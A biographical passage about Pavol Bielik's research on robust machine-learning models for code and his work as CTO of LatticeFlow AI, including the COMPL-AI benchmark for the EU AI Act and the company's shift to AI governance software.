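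This is strong evidence that the standard test overrated a sizeable share of published defences. It only partly answers Tramèr and colleagues, though. A search can find new combinations of known tricks, but an expert would still be needed to break a defence that requires a trick outside the search space. Chengyuan Yao of ETH was the first author, with Bielik, Petar Tsankov and Vechev as co-authors. By the time the paper came out in February 2021, Bielik and Tsankov listed LatticeFlow as their affiliation.

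Bielik lists several other papers from these years, none with him as first author. With Raphaël Dang-Nhu, Gagandeep Singh and Vechev, he applied adversarial attacks to probabilistic forecasting models (ICML 2020). *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), by Matthew Mirman and four others including Bielik, is about certification, the attempt to prove that no change within a given range can alter a model's answer. With 38 others, he wrote *Machine Learning for Health* (2021), on auditing and quality control of medical algorithms. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, he and Tsankov also co-wrote a 2021 case study on testing the robustness of traffic sign recognition.

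### The doctoral thesis

Bielik's thesis, which dblp lists as *Machine Learning and Synthesis of Robust Programs* (ETH Zurich, 2021), brings together most of this research. The examiners were Vechev, Marc Brockschmidt, Charles Sutton and Eran Yahav. The last three had all co-written papers on neural models of code that Bielik and Vechev cited in 2020, and Yahav co-authored a rival method for attacking such models by renaming variables.

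The first part of the thesis covers readable models learned from existing code, such as PHOG. In the next part, Bielik argues that accuracy is not enough, because a model is impractical and possibly unsafe if simple tidying of the code can cause it to make mistakes. He addresses robustness for both the readable rules of the static analyser and the neural type predictor. The final part covers two applications, InferUI and fastSMT.

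In a September 2020 workshop poster, Bielik (2020) compared the neural type predictor with the analyser based on learned programs, treating them as two approaches to the same question. Both train on altered programs that expose mistakes, discard irrelevant parts of the code, and can abstain from answering. To discard irrelevant code, the neural network removes links from a graph, while the learned program selects the nodes it needs.

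### Four founders and a seed round

Bielik founded LatticeFlow with Tsankov, Vechev and Andreas Krause in the summer of 2020. Zonebourse, an investor database, lists him as founder and technical head from 1 July 2020. The exact day may be a placeholder, but the month fits with ETH Zurich (2021), which described the company as six months old on 20 January 2021. Tsankov became chief executive and Bielik chief technology officer, and they still hold those posts.

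Vechev and Tsankov had co-founded ChainSecurity, which audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and which the accounting firm PwC bought in 2020. Vechev had also co-founded DeepCode. Vechev and his team had built ERAN, a system for proving that a neural network's answers are robust. According to a company press release on Startupticker, ERAN got the highest score at the first competition for such systems in July 2020. Krause, a machine-learning professor, headed the new ETH AI Center and was a founding co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center. Bielik brought his research on robust models and some experience from DeepCode, then a young company, where he had worked as a software engineer in 2016 and 2017, building infrastructure for learning from millions of open-source programs.

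They had worked together before, though not all four at once. CORDIS's publication list for *Learning from Big Code* includes the 2016 paper on learning from noisy data, by Bielik, Krause, Vechev and Raychev, and a 2018 paper on certifying the safety and robustness of neural networks, whose authors include Tsankov and Vechev. dblp lists no joint paper by Bielik and Tsankov from before 2021, so Vechev seems to have been the link between them.

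In January 2021 the company announced that it had raised $2.8 million in a round led by the investment firms btov and Global Founders Capital. *AI Startup Co-founded by Bulgarian Scientists Raises USD 2.8 Million*, Ilieva's report for the Bulgarian news agency BTA, describes it as a seed round. The press release calls it "Series B", but this must be a mistake, because that term refers to a much later stage of funding and the company was six months old.

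Large organisations were already using LatticeFlow's system, including the Swiss Federal Railways, the US Army and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The railways wanted to use machine learning to monitor their tracks and other infrastructure automatically, and were working with LatticeFlow, ETH and Siemens to make it reliable. In ETH's announcement, Bielik described the ability to "comprehensively assess the models" during development and in use as the first step towards making them reliable. The announcement's main example was a driver assistance system that misreads a stop sign because the sun is shining into the camera. The company was applying robustness to ordinary conditions like this as well as to deliberate attacks, and customers who run trains or cars probably worry more about ordinary conditions.

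Vechev and Krause have since left the board of directors, while Bielik and Tsankov remain on it, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *LatticeFlow AG*, an unofficial copy of Swiss register data from June 2026. LatticeFlow AI still lists Krause as its scientific advisor.

Bielik was probably still finishing his doctorate when LatticeFlow was founded. His thesis is dated 2021, and his poster from September 2020, two months after the founding, still gives ETH Zurich as his affiliation. He may have passed in 2020, since universities sometimes publish a thesis well after the examination. Biographies tend to put his doctorate before the company. His own page at the lab mentions LatticeFlow and adds that he obtained his PhD "before that", and S-GE, the Swiss trade promotion agency, called him a "former ETH researcher" in its report on the funding round.

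## Chief technology officer of LatticeFlow AI, 2022 to 2026

LatticeFlow started out testing models that work with images. By 2026 it was selling software for AI governance, meaning the rules, records and checks by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Bielik published much less research in these years, and he lists only one paper after 2021 on his page at the ETH lab.

### Blind spots and the first product

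The company's first product was a platform that diagnoses faults in image models and their training data. In 2022 LatticeFlow raised another $12 million. INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*, an announcement of the round, lists the US Army, Siemens and several Fortune 500 firms as customers and calls the product the first platform for "next-generation" AI. INSAIT is not a neutral source, since Vechev helped to found it and LatticeFlow was about to open an office next to it in Sofia. SiliconANGLE's *LatticeFlow releases framework for checking LLMs' compliance with the EU AI Act* (2024) puts the company's total funding at "more than $14 million", which matches this round plus the seed round, so the company had probably raised little else by October 2024.

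The faults that matter most to such a platform are blind spots, groups of similar inputs on which a model fails systematically although its average accuracy is high. Suppose a factory's model sorts 1,000 photographs of metal parts into good and defective and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95 percent. In 40 of the photographs, a lamp reflects off the metal, and the model gets only 10 of those right. It gets 940 of the other 960 right, or 98 percent. On a production line where a badly placed lamp caused this reflection in every photograph, the model's accuracy would be about 25 percent.

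Retraining can make this worse without anyone noticing. If a new version corrects 15 mistakes on ordinary photographs but makes five new ones on photographs with glare, overall accuracy rises to 96 percent, while accuracy under glare falls to 12.5 percent.

Finding the group is the hard part, because photographs are rarely labeled for conditions such as glare. A tester can sort them by brightness, camera angle or background and look for groups with unusually many errors. Two errors among four images may be chance, especially if the tester has looked through thousands of groups. But a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time should make about two errors on 40 images, so 30 errors point to a real fault. Unlike the adversarial examples in Bielik's earlier papers, a blind spot can cause errors without anyone tampering with the input.

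### The June 2024 roundtable

Company press releases contain little of Bielik's own thinking. In March 2024, for example, he and Tsankov welcomed two advisers in a generic joint statement issued through LatticeFlow AI. He was much more specific three months later in MLOps Community's *How to Build Production-Ready AI Models for Manufacturing* (2024), an online roundtable with engineers from Schneider Electric, the battery maker Ultium Cells and the insurance technology firm Tractable.

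His main complaint was that training algorithms are "optimized for the average case", while factories need models that handle the rare cases that stop the production line. In the example above, the glare photographs make up only 4 percent of the data, so they have little effect on the average. Bielik thought developers might have to change the algorithm itself to leave some margin for error. His 2020 paper on code had used a similar approach, training on the worst altered version of each program.

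He also warned that a better model can break the system around it. For example, if a camera model measures every part as two millimetres too wide, engineers might adjust a robot arm to subtract two millimetres. A new model that measures correctly would then make the arm miss.

For this reason Bielik distinguished a model that is better on average from one that is strictly better, meaning that it also keeps everything the old model got right. The retrained model in the glare example is not strictly better, because it gets five photographs wrong that the old model got right. Few retrained models would meet this standard, so companies need a compromise. Aniket Singh of Ultium Cells described one in which his team runs the new model alongside the old one, and people compare the results before the new model makes any real decisions.

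Bielik argued that engineers can look inside a conventional system and see why it made a decision. He said a company that replaces it with a model nobody can inspect needs a good reason, and then has to win back trust through careful system design and very thorough evaluation. He mentioned running several models at once and flagging cases where they disagree. This is quite different from his doctoral work, in which he often built models that a person could read. That is mostly not possible with large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

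Bielik acknowledged that testing also has limits. When customers show him pictures of a good part and a defective one, he sometimes can't see the difference, but someone with ten years' experience can. Sometimes even the expert needs more than a picture. Software can find a group of suspicious images, but it may still take an expert to say what is wrong with them.

Jürgen Weichenberger of Schneider Electric complained that a language model may give ten different answers when asked the same question ten times. Bielik replied that the problem was not new, and that five years earlier users had been just as unhappy when a model stopped detecting a defect because someone turned on a light or the camera moved by one degree. The comparison seems right from the user's point of view, but the causes differ somewhat. An image model usually gives the same answer to exactly the same image, while a language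 model often picks its words partly at random.

He said there was no framework for evaluating such systems. He announced that LatticeFlow would release one as open source, so that anyone could check a model against a set of properties and benchmarks. He didn't name it, but COMPL-AI, which appeared four months later, fits the description closely.

### From the EU AI Act to a benchmark score

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for high-risk ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams and sorting job applications as examples of high-risk uses. The Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, and extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" because of their high capabilities. Many of these rules are vague from an engineer's point of view. For instance,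 an AI system must allow "appropriate" explainability, but the Act doesn't specify how much is appropriate or how to measure it.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to turn the rules into something measurable. They started from six ethical principles in the Act and derived 18 technical requirements, which are measurable properties of an AI system. They found benchmarks for 12 of these. For corrigibility and explainability they knew of no adequate test, and the other four call for forms or summaries. Their evaluation covered 12 language models, with up to 23 benchmarks each. (The launch announcement counts 27 benchmarks, but some need information that the models' developers had not released, such as the training data.)

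The Act's fourth principle, transparency, shows how a legal requirement became a benchmark score. The principle includes "making humans aware that they communicate or interact with an AI system", and Article 50 makes this a duty for providers. Guldimann and colleagues derived a technical requirement from it, "Disclosure of AI Presence", and wrote a benchmark of 74 yes-or-no questions with the help of ChatGPT. Some questions are direct, such as whether the model is a human being, and others are misleading, such as whether it can verify its human status. A model's score is the share of questions where it answers that it is not human. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59 (44 of the 74), and Yi-34B scored 0.36.

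The next step is averaging. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, transparency combines four requirements:

(0.81 for capabilities + 0.93 for interpretability + 0.59 for disclosure + 0 for traceability) / 4 = 0.58

Every model scored zero on traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score of 0.77 is the average of the 0.58 and its scores for the other principles. The first principle, human oversight, has no score because it sets no technical requirement for the model itself.

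These totals depend heavily on which tests the team could run. Claude 3 Opus has no interpretability score, so its zero for traceability counts for a third of its transparency score instead of a quarter. It finished second overall with 0.82, behind GPT-4 Turbo with 0.84. If it had matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.93 for interpretability, it would have tied with GPT-4 Turbo. Guldimann and colleagues stressed that they did not intend a ranking, and the effect of missing tests is a good reason not to read the results as one.

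### Results for twelve models

The table shows some of the scores by requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

| Model | Capabilities | Robustness | Cyberattack resilience | Fairness | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
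| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Every model did well at avoiding toxic output, which Guldimann and colleagues attributed to the training developers already do to prevent it. General ability did not guarantee other qualities, and Qwen1.5-72B, though fairly capable, scored lowest on fairness and interpretability. The team concluded that developers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected much of what the Act requires.

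Small models were the least robust. One benchmark makes harmless changes to 500 multiple-choice questions, such as typing errors, synonyms and changes of dialect, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. These changes are similar to renaming the variables in a program, as in Bielik's earlier work. Every model tested kept at least 94 percent of its accuracy. The small models had more trouble with minor edits that should change the answer. In another benchmark, the model sees a film review and then an edited version with the opposite verdict. GPT-4 Turbo judged the edited version correctly 98.5 percent of the time, and Mistral-7B only 12 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so Mistral-7B seems to have mostly stuck with the verdict of the original.

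The fairness scores are less convincing. Each is the average of two tests. In one, the model estimates people's incomes and is scored on whether its estimates and errors differ between men and women. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88. In the other, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to a neutral user and then to one described by religion, race or some other attribute. The score is the overlap between the two lists, and GPT-4 Turbo got 0.13. The film test accounts for most of the poor result, but a model that gives a different list every time would also do badly on it without treating anyone unfairly. The income test has the opposite weakness, because a model that put everyone in the same bracket would get a perfect score.

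Guldimann and colleagues acknowledged similar problems elsewhere. All 12 models scored a perfect 1.00 for protecting personal data, but the test checks only whether a model can complete certain email addresses from one public dataset. The copyright test checks for passages from particular books, and no model scored below 0.98. Without access to the real training data, neither test is much evidence of whether a model has memorised things it shouldn't have.

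They found that no model they examined met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about their training data and methods.

Bielik's role in this work is unclear. He is tenth of the 12 authors and not one of the six marked as lead authors. Five of those six were at ETH, and the sixth, Velko Vechev, was at LatticeFlow, but SiliconANGLE credited the framework to LatticeFlow alone. Mislav Balunović, who had worked with Bielik on fastSMT, is also an author. Bielik had publicly announced a project of this kind, which suggests that he helped plan it, but there is no good evidence that he led it.

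### Why a score is not legal compliance

A high COMPL-AI score does not show that a product is legal. For example, Article 50 requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A website could presumably meet this requirement with a clear notice above the chat window, even if its model scored 0.59 on the disclosure benchmark. A telephone service using a model with a perfect score could still violate it if callers assumed the voice was human and never asked.

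Guldimann and colleagues likewise wrote that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. They said they could not translate scores into firm conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. In the launch announcement published by INSAIT (2024), European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the framework as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. Tsankov was more ambitious in the same announcement, describing the aim as AI systems "fully aligned" with regulation.

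A more basic objection is that the available benchmarks may measure the wrong things. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks at the centre of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Their criticism is of current evaluation practice as a whole, but it clearly applies to COMPL-AI, which mostly reuses benchmarks built for other purposes.

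The team has since rebuilt the benchmarks on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and replaced some tests that had become too easy, according to ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the page that hosts the project's code. The new list has no benchmarks for privacy or copyright; the team had learned little from the old ones. The team also plans to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which may partly answer Prandi and colleagues. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name.

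European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Those rules will apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most other rules have applied since August 2026.

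Only an official "harmonised standard" creates a legal presumption that a system following it complies with the Act. By October 2026 the EU had published just one for AI, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Two years after COMPL-AI's launch, most of the properties it measures therefore still have no official standard.

### The turn to AI governance

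COMPL-AI gave the company a way into a new market. In October 2024, the month COMPL-AI launched, LatticeFlow also received funding from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency. The company says it used Swiss government money to develop AI Assessments, a platform that connects governance with technical testing. For example, a compliance officer might have a written policy that a model must be fair, and such a platform should supply test results to support it.

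The company's press releases show the same change. The news items beneath *ETH Zurich, INSAIT, and LatticeFlow AI Launch the First EU AI Act* include one for Suite 2.0, which LatticeFlow promoted as a link between machine-learning operations, technical validation and regulation. Another reports that COMPL-AI had found weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias in DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. The older business also continued. Jumio, which verifies people's identities online, adopted LatticeFlow's platform to find the situations in which its own models fail.

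In January 2026 LatticeFlow bought AI Sonar, whose software scans a company's own servers and cloud accounts to find the AI systems it runs. Companies need to know which models they have before they can test them. According to The Recursive, LatticeFlow took over the product, its intellectual property and its engineering operations, and Dublin became LatticeFlow's third research and development site after Zurich and Sofia. Paul Mansfield, a former chief technology officer of CloudSphere, joined LatticeFlow as part of the deal and now heads engineering as a senior vice president.

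The company also worked with Unique AI, which makes AI software for financial firms, to draw up a governance blueprint based on guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. By July 2026 it was offering a governance platform together with AI Atlas. Two months later, in LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026), it announced what it called the first independent framework for measuring political bias in AI models. Academic researchers had been measuring political bias in language models for years, so this claim can be true only in a narrow sense.

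In July 2026 LatticeFlow AI still listed Bielik as chief technology officer. Its board consisted of Bielik, Tsankov, the chairman Andre Boisvert, and partners from the investment firms Atlantic Bridge and Open Ocean. Bielik's research collaborators at the company included Yannick Merkli, a former co-author who was an engineering manager, and Velko Vechev, a lead author of COMPL-AI who was director of AI user experience and research.
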